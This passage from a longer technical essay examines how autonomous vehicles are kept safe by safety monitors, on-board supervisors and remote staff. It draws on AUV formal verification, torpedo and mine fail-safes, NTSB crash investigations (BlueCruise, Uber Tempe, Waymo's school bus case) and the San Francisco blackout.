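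Under the code, a vehicle that seriously malfunctions must put itself into a safe state and help its crew locate and recover it. Operators must also have an emergency control that activates the safe state. The code allows for poor contact by calling for a link "as far as reasonably practicable" and an override within a time that suits the vehicle's operations.

The Lloyd's Register code sets goals and leaves the solutions to the designer, so it does not specify a safe state for an AUV under ice or near divers. It also excludes operator training and the risks from cargo and mission equipment, so it does not cover the accidental detonation of an explosive payload. The international code for remotely supervised ships does not fill these gaps, because it covers cargo ships.

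### What the Last Response Engine proof shows

The British company D-RisQ has been developing the Last Response Engine, a safety monitor that applies run-time assurance to a small autonomous underwater vehicle. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) modelled the monitor in *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM*, for a vehicle about 46 cm long that works in an enclosed pond. The monitor sits between the operator, who may be a person or the navigation software, and the autopilot, which takes instructions only from the monitor.

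| Mode | When the monitor enters it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Operator control | At power-up, after a task or on request | Passes on the operator's commands |
| Main operating | On request, if the AUV is slow and clear of obstacles | Advises a speed of 1 m/s |
| High caution | Near a static obstacle or on request | Advises a speed of 0.1 m/s |
| Collision avoidance | When an obstacle is on an unsafe course | Moves the AUV away |

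The monitor detects an unsafe course by calculating how close the AUV and the nearest moving obstacle will come if neither turns. For example, if the AUV is heading north at 1 m/s and an obstacle 5 metres ahead is heading south at 0.5 m/s, they approach each other at 1.5 m/s and will meet in about 3.3 seconds.

Foster and colleagues used Isabelle, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the model of the monitor can never deadlock, or reach a state in which no further action is possible. They also proved that the calculations for choosing the nearest obstacles keep the monitor's data consistent, so that an obstacle it selects as static is listed as static. Isabelle also checked the units, which prevents mistakes such as adding a distance to a speed.

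The verification did not prove that the AUV avoids collisions. The avoidance manoeuvre was still under development, so the model left it unspecified. The model also assumed adequate sensing. The vehicle's physical motion and the requirement that the monitor respond within 50 milliseconds were left for later work.

A monitor that is free from deadlock can still leave a vehicle out of contact waiting forever. In operator control mode, the monitor can always accept another command, so it is not deadlocked even if the operator cannot reach it. After avoiding a collision, it sets the vehicle's speed to zero and returns to this mode. If the operator is a person on a ship, someone still has to decide how long the AUV should wait before it surfaces.

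The model also classes an obstacle as static if it has no horizontal speed, so a diver rising straight up would count as static. It assesses only the nearest moving obstacle, even if one further away is approaching faster. The requirements let the AUV enter main operating mode only below 0.1 m/s, but the model also allows it at exactly 0.1 m/s. This mismatch is harmless, but the deadlock proof would not reveal a more serious one.

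In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) have since automated much of the work of turning written requirements into formal checks and adding the results to a safety case. Engineers can repeat the checks whenever the software changes. For the Last Response Engine, though, the property they verified was again freedom from deadlock.

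### Torpedoes and mines

Naval engineers faced the problem of making weapons fail safely out of contact long before anyone built an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), because a torpedo can sink the submarine that fired it.

In October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese transport in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo broke the surface, curved left and came back. Tang tried to steer clear, but the torpedo hit its stern about 20 seconds after launch. Seventy-eight men died and nine survived. Seven months earlier, USS Tullibee had fired two torpedoes at a ship near Palau and exploded within a couple of minutes. The only survivor concluded that one of the torpedoes had circled back.

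Torpedoes of that period already had a delay before the warhead armed, to protect the submarine during launch. The delay did not protect it from a circular run, because the torpedo could travel the arming distance before it came back around.

An anti-circular-run device shuts a torpedo down if it turns too far from its launch course, to keep it from circling back towards the submarine that launched it. The device does not need to recognise a submarine or receive a command. It needs to be independent of the gyroscope that steers the torpedo, because if that gyroscope wrongly indicated a straight course, a device relying on it would not detect the turn. Homing torpedoes are harder to protect against because they turn to follow a target. A simple limit on turning would stop them from working, so the safeguard also has to take account of where the launching submarine is.

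International law has required weapons like these to fail safely since the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines. The convention bans torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and an unanchored one must do so within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.

An anchored mine can meet the rule with a switch held in the armed position by the pull of its mooring cable. If the cable breaks, a spring moves the switch and disarms the mine. Like the AUV's electromagnet, this works without power, but rust or marine growth can jam the spring after years in the water. Sailors cannot assume a loose mine is safe, a problem they faced in 2022 when mines drifted off Turkey and Romania during the war in Ukraine.

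As worded, the convention's mine rules cover only mines that explode on contact, not mines that respond to a ship's magnetic field or sound. Even a mine that disarms itself correctly may have endangered the wrong ship for months while it was moored. The rules limit how long a weapon remains dangerous after control ends, but they leave open the question of human judgment over its targets.

### Large military vehicles

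Navies are now testing AUVs the size of small submarines. Excalibur, which the Royal Navy received in December 2025, is 12 metres long and weighs 19 tonnes (Barton, *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*). At 1 m/s, it has about as much kinetic energy as a 1.5-tonne car at 8 mph. That is nearly 400 times the energy of a 50 kg survey AUV at 1 m/s, so an uncontrolled ascent by Excalibur could sink a boat, while one by the survey AUV would be a small risk.

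Naval operators controlled Excalibur during an exercise in August 2025, but large AUVs also make decisions while submerged. BAE Systems demonstrated one called Herne off southern England (Wylie, 2024, *UK Demonstrates First Autonomous Extra Large Submarine*). Its software can choose whether to surface and send its findings or remain on station, according to Shephard Media's *First UK autonomous XL military submarine is put through in-water testing*. Staying submerged may be better for a covert mission, but it prolongs the time in which nobody can correct a mistake.

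*The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) is the most direct public account of how engineers assure such a vehicle. King and Nair applied the University of York's SACE method to a military demonstrator and linked the safety argument to the engineers' digital models of the vehicle. They struggled to find evidence that anyone had used SACE or this model-based approach on real systems, especially in defence, and had to work out some of the implementation themselves. Their account of the difficulties is useful to other engineers, but outsiders would need the safety evidence itself to judge whether the vehicle is safe.

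Secrecy makes that unlikely for a naval vehicle, and even civilian projects hold material back. *ACCESS* (2024) presents only some of the safety case for the AUV with the Last Response Engine, partly because of confidentiality.

Manufacturers are more willing to publish distances. RINA's *The extra-large AUV* reports that Dive-XL, a large vehicle made by the American company Anduril, completed a 100-hour voyage in 2024, and that Anduril's whole AUV fleet has run for 6,752 hours. If no vehicle had suffered a serious failure, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at one per 2,250 hours, or about one in every 23 voyages of 100 hours. That calculation also pools different kinds of AUV, and hours in open water are weak evidence of what a large one would do if it lost power beneath a ferry.

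## Can a supervisor on board take over in time?

Unlike the crew of an autonomous underwater vehicle, the driver of a level 2 car can see the road and immediately steer or brake. But the driver first has to notice that something is wrong, and the car may give no warning before it hits an object it has not detected.

### Why people supervise automation badly

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. Within half an hour, they were missing noticeably more of these double jumps than at the start.

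People miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, cites two laboratory studies of this. People needed less than half a second of video to judge 80% of road scenes correctly when half the scenes contained a hazard. When only 1% did, people who saw the scenes briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

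A more reliable car can therefore have a less reliable supervisor. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its wary driver misses one mistake in 1,000. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has come to trust it and misses one in five. One mistake now goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the system is 100 times more reliable. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer cannot assume that each improvement to a supervised system makes it safer.

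Drivers can also lose track of what the system is doing, which researchers call mode confusion. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and another that requires hands on the wheel. The car can switch between them during a trip, and a driver who misses the change may think the car needs less help than it does.

A driver who looks up after a distraction also has to work out where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving. This is especially hard at night. The main clue that a car ahead has stopped may be that it is growing larger in the driver's view, and the driver may not notice this in a very short glance.

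### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds (standard deviation 1.45), and the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something that needed their eyes. People who had already done one takeover in the same experiment were faster.

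The standard deviation measures the spread of group averages, so it understates how much individual drivers differ. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. A designer who allowed only the average time would leave the slowest drivers without enough.

Most of these experiments took place in simulators, with volunteers who were sober, rested and expecting something to happen. On a real road, the first emergency may come after a year of uneventful driving, at the end of a long day. Many experiments also measure the driver's response time from an alarm. That suits level 3, where the system asks the driver to take over, but a level 2 driver may have to notice the problem without an alarm. Drivers may also have a hand on the wheel before they understand the situation.

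### Two seconds at 72 mph

At 72 mph, a car covers 32.2 metres every second, so it travels 64 metres while the driver glances at a screen for 2 seconds. If a hazard appears at the start of that glance, the car covers those 64 metres before the driver begins to react.

In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which NTSB cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, and they crashed more often than those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds. These drivers were steering for themselves, so the delay could be longer for someone who is only supervising.

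Two seconds of reaction adds another 64 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes

32.2² / (2 × 7) = 74 m

The total is about 200 metres. From 45 mph, the same glance, reaction and braking take about 110 metres. Steering round the obstacle can take less room, but the driver has to know that the next lane is clear.

### The BlueCruise crashes

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along a freeway in San Antonio, Texas, in hands-free BlueCruise mode. It was night, but street lights lit the road, and the driver had a clear view for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres). The Ford was going 74.7 mph, above the 70 mph limit, when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The crash killed the Honda's driver. His alcohol level was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver to be drunk, which may be why he had stopped. Police found no sign that the Ford's driver was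 drunk.

The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. The car warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash to look at the road. In the last 5 seconds, the camera recorded him looking at the central screen for between 1 and 1.6 seconds at a time. He glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total according to NTSB, although another passage of its report gives about 1 second. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout.

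Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in the same mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL; the legal limit is 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though investigators could not tell how recently.

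The camera recorded her eyes as facing the road for all of the last 5 seconds before the crash, and the system rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from 2 seconds before the crash showed her holding what looked like a phone above the steering wheel, between her face and the windscreen.

In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. The Philadelphia car's combined radar and camera system registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, when emergency braking required 5. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

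On the road in Philadelphia, drivers could see at least 160 metres (524 feet) ahead if no traffic was in the way. At 72 mph, an attentive driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could have stopped in about 122 metres. A driver who glanced away for 2 seconds and then took another 2 seconds to react would have hit the Elantra at about 55 mph. At 45 mph, the same driver could have stopped with 50 metres to spare. These figures are the best case, because a car that swerved round the Elantra just before the crash may have blocked the view for part of the time.

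### Ford's explanation and the recommendations

Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. Its engineers worried that the sensors would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and that sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Emergency braking could work at higher speeds in principle, but Ford told the investigators that it did not expect the industry's current radar and camera systems to recognise a stopped vehicle reliably enough in such conditions. It said its approach to false alarms was consistent with the industry's.

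The NTSB largely accepted the technical point, concluding that both situations were probably beyond the cars' collision avoidance systems. Ford was therefore relying on drivers to make up for this weakness, but the owner's manual did not specifically state that, above 65 mph, the cruise control would ignore a stopped car.

The investigators blamed the drivers' distraction and over-reliance on the automation and, in the Philadelphia case, alcohol. They also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the speed limit and drive hands-free through roadworks with a reduced limit.

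The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be active whenever BlueCruise is on in new vehicles, limit speeding, and make the driver monitoring detect repeated short distractions and phones held in front of the driver's face. It asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new level 2 cars. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations.

A federal standard due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 partly addresses the problem by requiring emergency braking that avoids a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least activates at up to about 90 mph. NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury is below 1% at 39 mph, compared with about 76% at 74 mph.

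### How a car watches its driver

Most driver-monitoring cameras sit near the steering wheel and use infrared light, so they work in the dark. Software finds the pupils and estimates where the driver is looking. If the eyes are obscured, for example by sunglasses, it can use the angle of the head instead. Some cars also check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, using a sensor that detects either small turning forces or touch. A force sensor can miss a hand that is resting still, and it can mistake a weight hung on the wheel for a hand.

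BlueCruise divides the driver's surroundings into zones and counts the driver as looking at the road only when their gaze is on the windscreen. After 5 seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a message on the instrument display, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

A forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the 5-second timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look at a screen for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, looking away 96% of the time without triggering an alert. At 72 mph, the car would travel about 155 metres during each look at the screen.

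The camera in these cars was designed to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature looks for irregular steering by the driver, so it doesn't work when BlueCruise is steering and the driver has less to do to keep them awake.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets approval rules for level 2 systems in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The original version requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes and hands. Eye gaze is the main measure, and head position supplements it. Looking at the instrument panel does not count as watching the road.

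The regulation sets the latest times at which each warning must come. These are the limits for a driver who keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h:

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest response | Distance covered at 72 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tells the driver to look at the road | 161 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeats the warning more strongly, with sound or vibration | 258 m |
| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take over steering, or steering and speed | 419 m |
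| 18 seconds | Starts bringing the car to a safe stop | 580 m |

When the driver lets go of the wheel, the system must give a first warning within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. It must give a stronger warning no more than 10 seconds after the first. The original text left the rules for hands-free driving to be written later. If the car starts to stop itself more than once because the driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the manufacturer must prevent the system from being switched on again until the next trip.

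Ford's first alert at 5 seconds and its 0.2-second reset are the most lenient eye-monitoring settings the UNECE regulation allows. Those limits alone would not have caught the driver in San Antonio. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, for instance by making the driver watch the road for longer before the timer resets. NTSB wants Ford to make this change, although the regulation leaves the details to each manufacturer.

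The regulation would also have closed some of the other gaps. Emergency braking has to be working before the assistance can start. If the car detects a lower speed limit, it must reduce its maximum speed automatically, and drivers may not preset a margin above the limit. But drivers can still choose a higher speed themselves, and the automatic reduction works only if the car has the correct limit. In Philadelphia, the Ford's map still showed 55 mph instead of 45.

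Five seconds is a long time to wait for the first warning at motorway speeds. A shorter limit would produce more false alarms, which drivers may learn to ignore. A limit that varied with speed and traffic would make more sense than the same limit for a car in a queue and a car at 72 mph.

### Does monitoring help?

Monitoring keeps drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether that is enough to prevent a crash. In the study, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, which the automation ignored. Reminders had kept the drivers watching the road and holding the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Some of those who crashed had expected the car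 to avoid it.

The hardest failure for a camera to detect is a driver looking at the road without thinking about it. According to the UN rules, monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A system could require more than a glance, such as occasional steering, but that would remove some of the convenience people buy the feature for.

Drivers also adapt to the warnings. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They received nearly 4,000 reminders over about 12,000 miles and usually responded within 3 seconds, so the warnings rarely escalated. But about half of the reminders came when a driver already had a hand on the wheel. Over time, the drivers got better at satisfying the system and more often did other things soon after responding. The reminders changed their behaviour, but partly because the drivers learned from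 them how long they could look away.

Nobody has shown that level 2 systems reduce crashes beyond what emergency braking and warning systems already achieve. The NTSB cites an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models, which found that cars with partial automation had no lower crash rate than cars without it. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems with better monitoring.

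American crash reports cannot establish whether a supervisor on board can take over in time, because manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash from a post on an online forum and about the Philadelphia crash from the investigators a month later. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports of level 2 crashes and Ford 35. Tesla's cars reported most of these crashes automatically, so the difference is weak evidence of which company's drivers pay more attention.

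### The Uber crash in Tempe

A trained employee, like an ordinary driver, can fail to prevent a crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of an automated test vehicle killing a pedestrian.

The car was a Volvo with Uber's developmental automated driving system. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It was then roughly 110 metres away from her, nearly three times the distance it needed to stop. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier movements, so it often failed to predict that she would keep crossing.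 It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that the car was about to hit a bicycle. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to such an emergency, because false alarms had been causing unnecessary hard braking. During this "action suppression", the system checked the hazard while the safety driver was supposed to take over. By the time it ended, the collision was unavoidable, and in that case the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, but would have hit her at about 24 mph if it had begun to brake at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds.

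The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the braking on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber had therefore relied mainly on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to respond to sudden hazards. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it.

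Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, and nothing in the car warned her to look up. The NTSB named her distraction as the main cause and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as a contributing one. Uber later removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, installed real-time driver monitoring and put a second person back in the car.

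Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had a duty to watch the road and neglected it. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, with little help, and she was the only person convicted. Her case closely fits what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

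### Avride's safety drivers

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose robotaxis carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. In every crash, the automated system was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat. Only one account mentioned an operator trying to intervene, according to Jones's report for the Dallas station KERA, *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*.

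Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company explained that its cars could veer or change lanes into another vehicle with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. This is a reasonable defence of the operators, because a car that is 1 metre from its neighbour and drifts sideways at 1 m/s leaves the operator one second to react, less time than most takeovers took in the experiments.

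But sudden lane changes explain only some of the crashes. NHTSA's investigators also saw videos of cars failing to slow for stopped or slow-moving vehicles and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. An operator watching the road should often have more time in those cases, unless the car normally brakes so late that its mistakes look like its usual driving. The operator may then wait too long to see whether the car will brake, but taking over at every late approach would interrupt many safe manoeuvres.

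The 16 crashes cannot show how often Avride's operators fail, because a successful intervention leaves no crash to report. To estimate the failure rate, investigators would need to know how many times operators took over and judge what would have happened if they had not. Avride reviewed its records of takeovers and near misses for the recall, but the recall report does not give the number of either.

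Other companies' safety drivers have sometimes intervened before a crash without preventing it. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed reports of crashes involving automated vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. In ten of these crashes, an automated car with a safety driver sideswiped a vehicle going the same way, and in eight of those ten, the safety driver had deliberately switched the system off before impact. The counts do not show whether these drivers acted too late or whether taking over contributed to the crash.

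Avride says it fixed the problem mainly with software that blocks unsafe lane changes, which it finished installing in April. Since then it has been adding a warning to operators of an impending sideways collision. The warning should help an operator who has looked away, but only if the software detects the danger it has failed to avoid. Blocking unsafe lane changes is the better safeguard because it does not depend on anyone reacting within a second.

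## What can remote staff control?

A safety driver can brake directly, but remote staff see only what the vehicle's sensors send them, and their responses travel over a network that may be slow or fail. Their usefulness depends on how long the vehicle can operate safely without them.

### Watching, advising and driving

Companies use "remote operator" for people who watch a vehicle, people who advise it and people who steer it.

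| Job | Who decides what the vehicle does | Tolerable delay | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The vehicle's software; staff watch, and can send help or withdraw the vehicle from service | Seconds to minutes | The vehicle carries on, but staff no longer know where it is or what state it is in |
| Remote assistance | The vehicle's software, using a fact or suggestion from a person | Seconds or more, if the vehicle is waiting somewhere safe | The vehicle has to solve the problem itself or stay stopped |
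| Remote driving | The distant person | A fraction of a second, and less at higher speeds | The vehicle has lost its driver and must brake or drive itself at once |

The delays in the table are rough estimates, because American companies have no common limit. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them about their remote staff in February 2026. His office found that delays varied, and that each company seemed to decide for itself how long a delay was safe (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026).

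According to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, Waymo told Markey that the median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad, so half of messages take longer than that. A remote driver would face the delay twice, once when receiving video and once when sending a command. From an American centre, that is about 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 20 mph travels 2.7 metres. The imaginary robotaxi whose software could stop it 2 metres short of a pedestrian would therefore hit them under remote control, even if the remote driver reacted as fast as the software.

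Waymo's ordinary agents only give advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car. Particle News puts the speed at 2 mph, or less than half a metre in half a second. That is slow enough for remote driving on a clear street, but not when a person is trapped under the car, as in the Cruise crash. Tesla acknowledged that its remote staff occasionally drive its cars, according to TechYes (2026), but most of those cars still carried a safety driver in the front passenger seat. Markey's office argues that a car with nobody to back it up needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance. This is sensible because nobody on board can correct a bad answer from remote staff.

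### How a robotaxi gets help

When the car's software is unsure how to proceed, for example because a lorry blocks the lane, it sends a question to a remote assistance centre, where an agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras. Meanwhile, the software keeps working on the problem, and Waymo told Markey that the software resolves most requests before anyone responds. Otherwise, the agent answers the question or suggests what to do. The software compares the advice with what the sensors detect and can reject it. The car usually then drives on, but if it cannot, the company may have to send somebody to fetch it.

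Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. That is enough only because most cars need no help most of the time. The agents do not passively watch live video, so they are unlikely to notice a car that makes a mistake without requesting help. Remote assistance helps when the software detects its own uncertainty, but in the worst crashes the software often detected none.

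About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). TechYes adds that a substantial share of Waymo's agents have no American driving licence, though Waymo requires those in the Philippines to hold a local one. The lack of an American licence could matter where traffic rules differ. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay hardly matters to a car that is waiting for advice.

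### How an uncrewed aircraft handles a lost link

An uncrewed aeroplane cannot stop and wait for an answer, so its remote crew plan for a lost link before take-off. They load a route for the aircraft to follow if the link fails, and tell air traffic control where it will go.

In flight, the aircraft's computer checks for regular messages from the ground station. Short gaps are normal, so it waits a set time before treating the link as lost. In the United States, the aircraft's transponder then broadcasts 7400, the code for a lost control link, and the pilot telephones air traffic control. The aircraft flies to a holding point, often climbing to improve reception, and circles there while the computer tries to reconnect.

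The computer also has to limit how long the aircraft waits. If the aircraft has fuel for 150 minutes, needs 40 to reach its landing site and must keep 30 in reserve, it has to leave the holding point after 80 minutes. An aircraft that cannot land by itself needs a place to come down where it will not hit anyone. Small drones usually just climb to a preset height, fly back to where they took off and land.

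The lost-link procedure can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following the procedure, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

A robotaxi could not safely follow a fixed route without regard to traffic. But it already drives itself, so it can finish most trips without a link. Losing the link matters mainly when the car needs an answer from remote staff or is blocking somebody. Robotaxi companies could still copy the advance planning by agreeing with a city on side streets where cars would park if they lost contact, so that fire crews would know which streets to avoid.

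### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, the folding signs on its side, were out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop because the road was undivided.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo, approaching a school bus from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo and passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was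 hurt.

The record is preliminary, and in March the NTSB had not determined a cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is too strong. The agent made a mistake, but the software had also failed to identify a school bus with flashing lights in daylight. The magazine reports that Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin more than 20 times that school year, and Waymo had already recalled its software over the problem. Human drivers in the district did the same thousands of times.

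The agent worked in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented this mistake. A faster connection would not have helped either, because the car was already stopped.

### What would have caught the mistake?

Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that. The software can reject advice that conflicts with what it has already detected, such as a suggestion to drive through a wall that the lidar shows. In Austin, the car needed the agent to tell it whether the bus was signalling, so it had no firm finding of its own to check the answer against.

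The car was waiting for an answer from a remote agent, and it passed the bus because the answer was wrong. Waymo says that its agents do not control the cars, and nobody in Michigan touched the steering or the accelerator. But an answer that a car acts on in this way needs nearly as much protection against error as a driving command.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the agent's mistake. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Two separate questions would have removed the ambiguity, and a "cannot tell" button would let an agent with a poor view avoid guessing. The NTSB's account does not describe what the agent saw. A flashing light can appear to be off in a still picture, so the screen should show several seconds of video and a close view of the stop arms. The cars driving past may also have suggested that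 the bus was not signalling.

A better safeguard could hold the car on one agent's "yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "no". A wrong "yes" only makes the car wait a little longer, whereas after a wrong "no" the car may hit a child. However, two agents looking at the same pictures could make the same mistake.

The car could also be barred from passing any vehicle that might be a school bus until the stop arms fold or the bus drives away. This rule would have prevented the Austin violation whatever the agent answered. But a bus that broke down with its lights on could hold up the car for an hour, so a senior staff member would have to review the case after a few minutes.

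To find out how often agents make such mistakes, a company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' work. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo was testing the lighting patterns of stop arms with the school district. Those tests may improve the software, but they would not measure the agents' error rate.

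### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requested confirmation from remote assistance and waited at the junction until an agent replied. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. On that Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

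In a filing to a California regulator, Waymo (2026) described how the problem developed. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

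Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, and one car could stop several times.

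The authority also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might instead have rejected all the advice they received, or that the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account points to a backlog, which suggests that it had more requests than its agents could handle. In Fortune, Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars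 had trouble.

Smith also questions whether such a car is really level 4. He thinks level 3 is arguably the better label if the car simply pauses in a live lane to wait for a person, in a way that a human driver would not. He has a point, because a level 4 system has to perform the fallback itself, and a car waiting in a junction relies on somebody else for part of that.

### How a queue stops a fleet

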